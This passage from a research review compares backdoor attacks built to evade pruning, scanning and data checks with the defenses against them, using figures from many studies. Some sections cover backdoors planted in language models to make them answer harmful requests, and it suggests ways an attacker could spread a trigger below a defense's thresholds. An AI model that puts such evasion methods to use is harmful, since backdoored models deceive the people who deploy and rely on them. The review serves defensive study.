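Activity that reliably accompanies a trigger may have little influence on the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found directions that detected the French trigger perfectly in the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block. Removing those directions had little effect on the model's choice of language. But when they removed selected directions from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the share of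 triggered texts that continued in French fell from 82% to 3%.

By analogy, a high TAC shows that a neuron responds to the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on that neuron. The same caution applies to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found that in backdoored models, the 1% of attention heads most focused on particular words attended much more to trigger words than to other words. The backdoor may not depend on all of these heads.

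Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors that made language models answer harmful requests. They measured each trigger's TAC, the average change it causes in each layer's activations, and compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

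Different triggers with the same goal therefore seem to push the model in similar directions, although the researchers note that similar outputs may explain part of the resemblance. The measure doesn't show how many neurons each backdoor shifts. Two backdoors would have a similarity of 1 if both shifted the same single neuron in the same direction, or if both shifted the same thousand neurons in the same proportions.

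## What the attacker gives up

An attacker who hides a backdoor from pruning still needs a model that people will use and a trigger that works. Liu and colleagues assumed that customers test a model on data the attacker has never seen and reject it if its accuracy falls below a threshold, such as one set in a service agreement. Any accuracy lost to hiding the backdoor brings the model closer to rejection.

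### Accuracy and success before any defense

The best way to measure what the attacker gives up for evasion is to compare an ordinary backdoored model with one that also went through the evasive step. If a study compares the evasive model only with a clean one, the difference also includes the effect of the backdoor itself. Arrows in the table point from the comparison model to the evasive one.

| Attack and setting | Compared with | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
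|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning-aware, faces | Ordinary backdoor | 97.8% → 97.4% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Pruning-aware, speech | Ordinary backdoor | 99.0% → 98.8% | 77.0% → 78.0% |
| Pruning-aware, traffic signs | Ordinary backdoor | 84.9% → 82.0% | 99.1% → 89.9% |
| Adversarial embedding | Ordinary backdoor | Graphs only | Graphs only |
| Xia and colleagues' three-layer matching, average | Ordinary backdoor | 90.7% → 90.2% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
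| Grond, InceptionNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Same attack without the injection step | 87.8% → 87.1% | 96.8% → 96.9% |
| Grond, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% poisoning | Clean model | 94.8% → 93.4–94.2% | 98.0–99.4% |
| DFST before detoxification, faces, VGG | Clean model | 83.1% → 80.7% | 85.2% |
| DFST before detoxification, faces, ResNet50 | Clean model | 81.9% → 79.4% | 92.0% |
| DFST before detoxification, ImageNet | Clean model | 91.2% → 90.4% | 99.0% |
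| DFST before detoxification, CIFAR-10, three networks | Clean model | 0.2 to 0.5 points higher | 97.8–98.5% |
| DFST before detoxification, traffic signs, three networks | Clean model | From 0.7 points lower to 0.4 higher | 98.9–99.9% |
| DSA, CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 90.6–91.3% | 97.8–100% |
| DSA, traffic signs | Nothing | 91.6–94.2% | 98.7–99.5% |
| DSA, TinyImageNet | Nothing | 83.1–86.6% | 98.4–100% |

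On traffic signs, the pruning-aware model had 2.9 points lower clean accuracy and 9.2 points lower attack success than the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues described the two models' clean accuracy as the same, which fits their speech results better, where the difference was about three of 1,684 test recordings. Fine-Pruning later raised the accuracy of both traffic-sign detectors to about 87%, so the pruning-aware detector's neurons could have learned to be more accurate. But Fine-Pruning also weakened the backdoor, so the attacker might not have been able to get the higher accuracy and keep the trigger working.

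Tan and Shokri show their attack's results without a defense only as the starting points of graphs. The closest numerical result comes from Xia and colleagues, who also penalized differences between clean and triggered activations and lost half a point of accuracy.

The DFST figures describe models after the first round of poisoning, before the detoxification that is meant to hide the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report only small fluctuations during detoxification, but their graphs cover the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models and leave out the face models, which had lost the most accuracy. The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes a sample of 200 images per application, which would make every figure a multiple of half a percentage point, but most of the published figures aren't. If the sample was 200, the 2.4-point loss in the VGG face model would be about five images, which could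 easily be chance.

Grond's injection step lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in InceptionNeXt, and it lowered attack success only from 98.6% to 98.0% in ResNet-18. The attacker loses more by poisoning fewer images. Success fell to 93.5% at a 1% poisoning rate and 92.9% at 0.5%, while most of the ordinary attacks in the study, all run at 5%, succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The clean labels seem to cause this loss. When Xu, Koffas and colleagues relabeled the poisoned images instead, Grond succeeded 100% of the time at all three rates.

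Wang and colleagues state that DSA keeps accuracy within 1% to 2% of clean models. Their results tables include no clean model, but the BadNets models in the same study are a rough substitute. DSA's accuracy was 0.2 to 1.4 points lower than theirs on CIFAR-10, 1.3 to 1.8 points higher on traffic signs, and up to 3.8 points higher on TinyImageNet. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model that much better at recognizing ordinary photographs, so differences of this size probably reflect variation in training.

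Adap-Blend is the clearest example of trading attack success for stealth. Its disguise lowered attack success by about 13 points, and adding more correctly labeled triggered images lowered it by another 20.

### Ten attacks under one protocol

Tajalli and colleagues trained ten attacks under the same protocol, with a clean ResNet-18 for each dataset. The table gives results for eight of them at the higher poisoning rate tested (DFBA poisons no data). Each cell shows the change in clean accuracy, in points, followed by the attack success rate.

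| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | −0.2; 100% | −0.4; 100% | −0.8; 100% | +0.6; 100% |
| Blended | −0.4; 99.8% | −0.9; 99.7% | −1.0; 99.4% | +0.9; 98.9% |
| WaNet | −1.3; 98.5% | −6.5; 99.8% | −1.3; 99.9% | −1.1; 97.2% |
| Adap-Blend | −0.7; 53.9% | −1.5; 90.6% | −1.6; 96.4% | −0.1; 94.9% |
| DFST | +0.3; 100% | +0.3; 100% | 0.0; 100% | +1.0; 99.5% |
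| DFBA | −0.4; 100% | −1.3; 100% | −3.3; 100% | −0.1; 100% |
| Narcissus | −0.3; 100% | −0.3; 70.9% | −0.2; 98.8% | +0.1; 86.1% |
| Grond | 0.0; 92.9% | +1.4; 58.7% | −0.2; 76.3% | −0.7; 60.2% |

WaNet, which was designed to hide the trigger in the image rather than in the weights, lost the most accuracy. DFST lost none, which suggests that the attack did not have to reduce accuracy in the 2020 face models.

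Grond kept its accuracy but had a much lower attack success rate than Narcissus, which is the most useful comparison because it also uses clean labels, had the same poisoning rates, and has no injection step. Grond's success rate was lower by 7 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100, 23 on Tiny-ImageNet and 26 on Imagenette. Part of that gap may come from the triggers, since Narcissus uses a stronger trigger on the finished model than in training. But the injection step may also contribute. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that it barely reduced attack success on CIFAR-10, but it may reduce it more on the other datasets, where nobody has published a test of Grond with and without the step.

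### Training time

A DFST attack takes six to nine hours on one consumer graphics card, and more than half of that time is spent on the network that adds the sunset style. Cheng and colleagues treat the amount of computation as adjustable, since an attacker with more computing power can use a more complex trigger and run more rounds of detoxification.

DSA's trigger generator took 162 minutes to train for CIFAR-10, compared with less than a minute to prepare the triggers for BadNets, Blended or SSBA. Training is slow because the nested optimization takes 60,000 steps for the density estimator and 4,500 for the generator. Each generator step also needs another 20 to 40 rounds of calculation to account for how the best estimator would change in response. But the attacker trains the generator only once and can then use it to poison data for any number of victims. Two other attacks with optimized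 triggers took 98 and 152 minutes, so most of DSA's training time comes from optimizing a trigger at all.

Tan and Shokri needed 1,000 epochs of training to evade pruning, ten times the 100 they used for their ordinary backdoored models. Grond's attacker has to train a surrogate model for as many epochs as the final one, which roughly doubles the training. The injection step takes little compute because it needs only the weights. The pruning-aware attacker trains the network at least twice, and again each time they restore a neuron.

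None of these drawbacks would stop a determined attacker working with small image classifiers. They could matter more for large models, where ten times as much training would be expensive.

### Access, surrogates and visibility

The pruning-aware attack, adversarial embedding, DFST and Grond all require control of training, so their attackers have to persuade someone to use a finished model. DSA's attacker only has to get images into a dataset. Grond's attacker can't simply switch to that approach, because the versions that relied on poisoned data alone did not survive CLP.

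Grond and DSA also depend on surrogate models, which the attacker trains on clean data for the same task. With the smallest surrogate, DSA still succeeded more than 99% of the time without defenses, but its backdoor was much easier to remove. For Grond, using a surrogate of the same design as the final model lowered the success rate without defenses in three of four networks, by as much as 15 percentage points in DenseNet121, and did not always make the backdoor harder to remove.

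Another drawback is a more noticeable trigger. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that attacks leave in the image, the activations and the weights, and no type of attack kept all three small. Clean-label attacks, which include Grond, left small traces in the weights but large ones in the image. On traffic signs, Xu, Koffas and colleagues allowed Grond's trigger to change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit they used on CIFAR-10. DFST also tends to change images more than most attacks do. An attack that is hard to detect by inspecting neurons may therefore be easier to detect by inspecting inputs.

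### Why the comparisons are weak

Most of the accuracy losses are smaller than the differences between runs or studies. The Grond paper gives three clean accuracies for the attack on ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, 93.4%, 93.8% and 94.2%, which are 0.6 to 1.3 points below that of its clean model. Attack success can vary far more. At the same poisoning rate, on the same dataset and type of network, Adap-Blend succeeded 53.9% of the time in Tajalli and colleagues' study, 95.4% in Wang and colleagues' and 99.7% in the Grond paper.

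Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance, but few papers report them. Wang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments 50 times but report the spread only for results after a defense. Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained 20 Grond models at each poisoning rate for a detection test, but they give only a single figure for each of their main results.

The attacks used different networks, datasets and definitions of success, so they can't be ranked by how much the attacker gives up. In the 2018 traffic-sign test, for example, any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the network output one chosen class.

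Choudhary and colleagues used a better design because their noise-only copies let them separate the effect of the noise from that of the backdoor. Their backdoored models lost up to 8.5 points of accuracy, a larger drop than most attacks planted through training caused. This may be because they edited a finished model, whereas training lets the rest of the network adjust to the backdoor.

### Whether evasion has to cost anything

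In the direct comparisons, evasion lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points, usually by less than one. Its effect on attack success ranged from a one-point gain to a loss of about 13 points, which occurred with the standard version of Adap-Blend. The looser comparison between Grond and Narcissus suggests that attack success can fall further on harder datasets.

These are measurements of particular attacks, and a better attack might give up less. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reports a trade-off between how well an attack works and how inconspicuous its trigger is, especially on complex data. This is also an experimental result, and it concerns the image, not the number of neurons. Eggen and colleagues found that their attacker could trade attack success for stealth by changing the strength of the edit, but this doesn't rule out a different method that improves both.

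One strict form of stealth does have an unavoidable price. Suppose an attacker wants triggered inputs to be indistinguishable from clean inputs of all classes in a layer. Then

attack success ≤ *q* + *d*

where *q* is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and *d* is the largest gap that any test of the layer's activations could achieve between the share of triggered inputs it flags and the share of clean ones. The bound holds because the model's own answer is such a test. If *q* is 10%, an attack that succeeds 99% of the time must leave *d* at 89 points or more. But the attacker can avoid this conflict by making triggered inputs resemble only clean inputs of the target class. The bound also places no limit on how many neurons carry the trigger. In the toy layer, a shift of 50 had the same effect on the output whether it came from one neuron or from 100.

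Some theoretical results, however, suggest that an attacker can spread a backdoor across many neurons with almost no loss of accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) cites two proofs, by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Pichler and colleagues, that detecting a backdoor can be infeasible under specific assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor is spread through a whole hidden layer, and if their assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Measuring accuracy on a set of test images is an efficient test, so the backdoored network can't be noticeably less accurate.

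That proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Nobody has proved whether an attacker must give something up to spread a backdoor across many neurons in the deep, trained networks used in the experiments.

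## Which defenses still work

An attacker may be able to hide a backdoor from pruning without losing much accuracy, but a defender can also retrain the model, scan it for a trigger, or inspect the training data and the inputs. None of these defenses works against every attack. FT-SAM has the best record for defenders who have a finished image classifier and some clean images, although it failed against Grond in ResNet-18.

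### Repairing the model

The matrix shows how often each trigger still worked after a defense. "Caught" means it worked less than 20% of the time, "weakened" means 20% to 60%, and "missed" means more than 60%. "Untested" means that neither the attack's designers nor Xu and Koffas ran the test. The results for DSA and the pruning-aware attack come from their designers. The rest come from Xu and Koffas, who used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. BadNets and Narcissus, which have no feature meant to resist pruning, are there for comparison.

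| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Missed | Caught | Weakened | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Narcissus | Missed | Weakened | Missed | Missed | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Pruning-aware attack | Caught on faces and speech, weakened on traffic signs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
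| Adversarial embedding | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Adap-Blend | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Weakened | Weakened | Caught |
| DFST | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Grond | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| DSA | Missed | Untested | Untested | Missed | Untested | Untested | Missed |
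| DFBA | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Weakened |

Fine-Pruning, the oldest defense, failed against six of the eight attacks researchers tested it on. The row for adversarial embedding is empty because Tan and Shokri tested Neural Cleanse's pruning rule instead, and the other six defenses did not exist in 2019.

Whether a defense works can depend on the network and dataset. FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST each caught Grond in at least one test on another network, and FST weakened DSA in five of six tests on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defenses and five common attacks, and also found that how well a defense worked depended substantially on the test setup.

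### Does retraining beat pruning?

Xu and Koffas concluded that retraining generally works better than pruning. They suggested this is because retraining can change every neuron, while pruning changes only a few. Averaging their results over the 12 earlier attacks makes this advantage less clear.

| Defense | Type | Average attack success left | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Pruning, then retraining | 56% | 100% |
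| ANP | Pruning | 16% | 68% |
| CLP | Pruning | 23% | 100% |
| RNP | Pruning | 23% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning only | Retraining | 43% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | Retraining | 5% | 24% |
| I-BAU | Retraining | 28% | 100% |
| FST | Retraining | 31% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Retraining | 38% | 100% |

The average attack success rate was 29% after the four defenses that prune, and the same after the five that only retrain. FT-SAM, which retrains, did far better than all the others, but ANP, which prunes, did better than the other four retraining methods. Being able to change every weight evidently isn't enough to make a defense effective, since ordinary fine-tuning can do that too and still left an average success rate of 43%.

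Retraining worked better than pruning against the two earlier attacks that survived pruning best. Narcissus succeeded 85% of the time on average after pruning and 64% after retraining, and Adap-Blend 66% and 33%. On ImageNet200, the eight earlier attacks had an average success rate of 33% after retraining with either FT-SAM or I-BAU, and 69% after CLP, the only pruning method tested there. Pruning worked better against DFBA, which succeeded 5% of the time after pruning and 55% after retraining. Neither type of defense helped much against Grond, which at a 5% poisoning rate still succeeded 92% of the time after pruning and 93% after retraining.

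### Scanning a finished model

A scanner checks a model for a backdoor so that the user can reject the model if it has one. Xu and Koffas trained 20 Grond models at each of three poisoning rates and ran five scanners on them, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse and Tabor search for a patch of pixels, FeatureRE searches the model's hidden features, and Unicorn searches several kinds of change to the image. BTI-DBF trains a network to alter images while preserving the features that the model uses for clean images.

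| Scanner | Models flagged at 5% poisoning | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tabor | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unicorn | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No scanner flagged more than 25% of the backdoored models. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of clean models each scanner flags. If Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models, its best result here would not show that it can detect these backdoors. Unicorn's result is odd because Xu and Koffas also report that it tends to name every class as a backdoor target, even in clean models.

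Scanners did no better against the other evasive attacks. Neural Cleanse and ABS missed all nine detoxified DFST models. Wang and colleagues found that DSA models also stayed below Neural Cleanse's detection threshold on all three datasets, because DSA's trigger differs from image to image and leaves no common patch to reconstruct.

### Inspecting the training data

Someone who trains a model on other people's data can look for poisoned examples. This doesn't require finding the neurons that carry the backdoor, so spreading the trigger across neurons doesn't directly help the attacker.

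CT, the data-inspection method that Xu and Koffas tested, trains a model on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels stop the model from learning what birds or trucks look like, but they don't interfere with the link between a trigger and its target class. If the model still predicts an image's label correctly, the image probably contains a trigger.

CT found every BadNets image at all five poisoning rates tested. Its results on Grond were much less consistent.

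| Grond images in the data | Found by CT | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 2,499 (99.96%) | 671 (1.4%) |
| 1,250 (2.5%) | 115 (9%) | 7,220 (15%) |
| 500 (1%) | 208 (42%) | 6,690 (14%) |
| 250 (0.5%) | 90 (36%) | 6,738 (14%) |
| 150 (0.3%) | 29 (19%) | 6,349 (13%) |

At 2.5%, CT was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. Xu and Koffas attribute the failures to Grond's trigger pattern, which is made of the target class's own features, so the random labels disrupt the model's response to the trigger as well. That doesn't explain why CT found nearly all the poisoned images at 5%. They also shortened one stage of CT to save time, which may have weakened it.

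Removing the flagged images would not have been enough at a 1% poisoning rate, because it would have left 292 poisoned images and Grond had succeeded 92.9% of the time with only 250. But the attacker also controlled training in that experiment. A defender who can run CT trains the model themselves, so the attacker can't use Grond's injection step. Without that step, CLP cut the attack's success in ResNet-18 to 4.0%, so this defender faces a weaker attack than the version of Grond in the matrix.

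### Checking inputs

A defender can also look for triggers in images submitted to a deployed model. Scale-up multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's answer stays the same, since a trigger often survives this scaling better than ordinary content does. IBD-PSC uses the same test but scales the model's weights instead of the pixels.

Neither Scale-up nor IBD-PSC worked on Grond. Scale-up flagged 7% to 24% of triggered images, depending on the poisoning rate, and 16% to 18% of clean ones. IBD-PSC flagged no triggered images, although it had caught every triggered image from the BadNets and Blended attacks.

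IBD-PSC's scores still separated triggered images from clean ones at the two lower poisoning rates, but in the wrong direction. A detector's AUC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Grond models with 1% and 0.5% poisoning, the AUC was 0.06 and 0.11, which means triggered images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones. A defender who flagged unusually low scores would have had an AUC of 0.94 and 0.89. This wouldn't have helped at 5% poisoning, where the AUC was 0.57, and an attacker who expected the reversed test might be able to evade it.

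Wang and colleagues tried two other methods on DSA. STRIP overlays other images on the input and flags the input if the model's prediction remains unusually confident. STRIP failed because DSA's images behaved like clean ones. SampDetox, which disturbs images to disrupt any trigger in them, cut DSA's success rate to 17.0%, with clean accuracy at 90.3%. That counts as catching DSA by the matrix's standard, although the success rates of the six other attacks fell further, to between 1.5% and 7.6%.

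### Who can use each method

What a defender can do depends on what they have.

| Defender | Available defenses |
|---|---|
| Customer who can only send inputs to a model | Input checks that need only the model's answers, such as Scale-up |
| Buyer who has the weights but not the training data | Scale-up and IBD-PSC, scanners, pruning and retraining |
| Developer who trains on data from others | All of the above, plus CT, Activation Clustering and spectral signatures |

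A buyer needs clean images for every pruning or retraining method except CLP. It is less clear who can use SampDetox. Wang and colleagues describe it as a filter for training data, but the original paper's title calls it a "black-box" defense, which suggests it works without access to the model's weights.

Data inspection can help the victims of DSA and Adap-Blend, who train on the poisoned data themselves, but not those of Grond, DFST or adversarial embedding, who receive a finished model. Even if the seller provided a copy of the training data, the buyer couldn't be sure it was the data used to train the model.

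### Newer ways to find the neurons

Researchers still develop defenses that search for backdoor neurons or weights. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) look for a pruning mask that disables the backdoor by removing certain weights. They test the mask by reversing it, so that the model keeps the weights the mask would have removed. If the mask is right, the reversed model should still have the backdoor. The defender uses the reversed model to construct possible triggers from clean images, uses those triggers to improve the mask, and repeats the process.

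The abstract reports better results than earlier pruning methods and results competitive with retraining, but it mentions no test against an attack designed to evade the masks. An obvious way to try would be to make the backdoor depend on the same weights as the model's normal task, because a mask can't cleanly separate two tasks that share weights. The method does select weights important to both tasks, however, so it may cope with some overlap.

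*CL-Guard*, which Xiao, Huang and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, starts from the neurons that the model needs for clean images. It scores each neuron's contribution to the model's predictions and keeps the most important 60%. It switches off the others and trains the ones it kept on clean data. It then gradually brings weights back, using a second copy of the network to decide which ones are useful.

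With 10% of the clean training data, CL-Guard cut the average success rate of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 2.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. FT-SAM cut it to 8.0%. The difference was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where nine attacks had an average success rate of 2.1% after CL-Guard and 33% after FT-SAM, though CL-Guard lowered average accuracy by almost five points. On CIFAR-10, CL-Guard reduced the success rate of SSBA, an attack that had resisted pruning in earlier tests, to 0.7%.

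Some of the competing defenses may have been badly tuned. In this comparison, ANP left BadNets with an 86% success rate and lowered accuracy to 58%. But Xu and colleagues used the same toolkit, dataset, network and poisoning rate in *TARE*, and ANP removed BadNets in all 11 runs.

Xiao and colleagues tested CL-Guard against 11 attackers, none of whom knew about the defense. They write that it resists adaptive attacks because it makes no assumptions about the trigger, but it does assume that backdoor neurons contribute little to clean predictions. The pruning-aware attack violated a similar assumption in 2018. If an attacker put the backdoor in the 60% of neurons that CL-Guard keeps, the defense would have to rely on retraining to remove it.

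### Critical neurons in language models

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, apply the idea to language models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. Their method, DeCNIP, has three steps:

1. The defender searches for a string of three tokens (words or word fragments) that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.
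2. They compare each neuron's average activation with and without the string. A neuron counts as critical if its activation rises by more than a set amount and a set percentage, or if it changes sign by a large enough margin.
3. They multiply the weights of the critical neurons by a small number, which weakens the neurons without deleting them.

Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP lowered the average success rate of the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. The best of seven other defenses, fine-tuning on safety examples, lowered it to 22.6%. DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. In a model with 70 billion parameters, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

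The search in these tests accepts a string only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, a threshold that a real defender couldn't apply without knowing that trigger. The strings it found looked like gibberish and had little or no relation to the real triggers. Such searches can also find strings that defeat the safety training of models without backdoors, so some of these may be ordinary jailbreaks. Running the search on clean models would show how many.

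None of the four attacks was designed to evade DeCNIP. DeCNIP classified a neuron as critical only if its average activation changed by at least a threshold of 1 to 1.5, depending on the model. An attacker who spread the trigger's effect so that every neuron's activation changed by 0.5, as in the toy layer, would stay below that threshold. The defender could lower the threshold, but would then weaken many neurons that the model needs.

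### Measuring what a defense costs

Researchers usually measure a defense's side effects by how much clean accuracy a backdoored model loses. That drop combines the effect of removing the backdoor with damage the defense would do to any model. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues measure this damage separately by applying the same defense to a twin of each backdoored model, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. They call the twin's drop in clean accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

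ANP lowered the accuracy of BadNets models by about 6.5 points and that of their twins by 2.5. The 2.5-point figure is optimistic because the toolkit uses the attack success rate to set how much to prune, and a defender can't measure that rate without the trigger. With a pruning rule that ignored attack success, the twins lost 6.4 points of accuracy.

In the first comparison, the backdoored models were 2.1 points less accurate than their twins before the defense and 6.1 points less accurate afterward. The extra loss is 4.0 points if the initial gap is subtracted and 6.1 points if it isn't. The 4.0 points are not simply the effect of removing the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues don't attribute either figure to removal.

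The usual measure can also hide a loss of accuracy caused by a defense. Fine-Pruning raised the accuracy of the BadNets models by 0.2 points but lowered that of their twins by 1.1. The toolkit's default settings for three attacks never reduced the learning rate, which left some models undertrained. Retraining improved these models whether or not they had a backdoor. With the default settings, three defenses raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by an average of 1.8 points. With the learning rate setting corrected, they lowered it by an average of 0.8.

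This matters to anyone who plans to treat every downloaded model. If a fraction *p* of the models have backdoors, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) · (loss on a clean model) + *p* · (loss on a backdoored model)

If one model in a hundred is backdoored, ANP's BadNets figures give an average loss of 0.99 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 6.5, or about 2.5 points. Nearly all of that loss comes from damage to clean models.

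ANP lowered the clean accuracy of the 5% Grond model by 2.0 points, about as much as it did for the twins in *TARE*, but the attack success rate fell only from 98% to 94%.

### Combining defenses

The main argument for combining defenses is that they fail against different attacks. All 12 earlier attacks in Xu and Koffas's comparison failed against at least one of the nine repair methods. For example, Adap-Blend still succeeded 22% of the time after FT-SAM, but only 1.2% of the time after FST. If a defender could always get the better result of these two methods, 11 of the 12 attacks would succeed about 5% of the time or less, and Narcissus would succeed 24% of the time.

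That is a best case, because Xu and Koffas ran each method separately. A second defense would start from a model that the first had already changed, so it might do better or worse than it would alone. Fine-Pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, did better than fine-tuning alone on the 2018 speech backdoors but worse in one of two studies of DFST.

Even combined, scanners miss many backdoored models, and combining them adds false alarms. At a 5% poisoning rate, the five scanners together flagged between 5 and 13 of the 20 models backdoored with Grond, depending on how much their detections overlapped. At 0.5%, they flagged only three or four. If each scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, independently of the others, the five together would wrongly flag 23%.

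An attacker can also prepare for a combination of defenses. Grond's injection step copies only CLP, but the finished ResNet-18 model resisted all nine repair methods, so adding more repair methods may not help much. Combining repair with a check on inputs seems more promising, because Tajalli and colleagues found that clean-label attacks such as Grond leave large traces in the image. Scale-up and IBD-PSC did not catch those traces in their standard form. For a buyer facing Grond, the most promising option in these tests is IBD-PSC with its scores reversed, but it would have worked only on the models with 1% and 0.5% poisoning.
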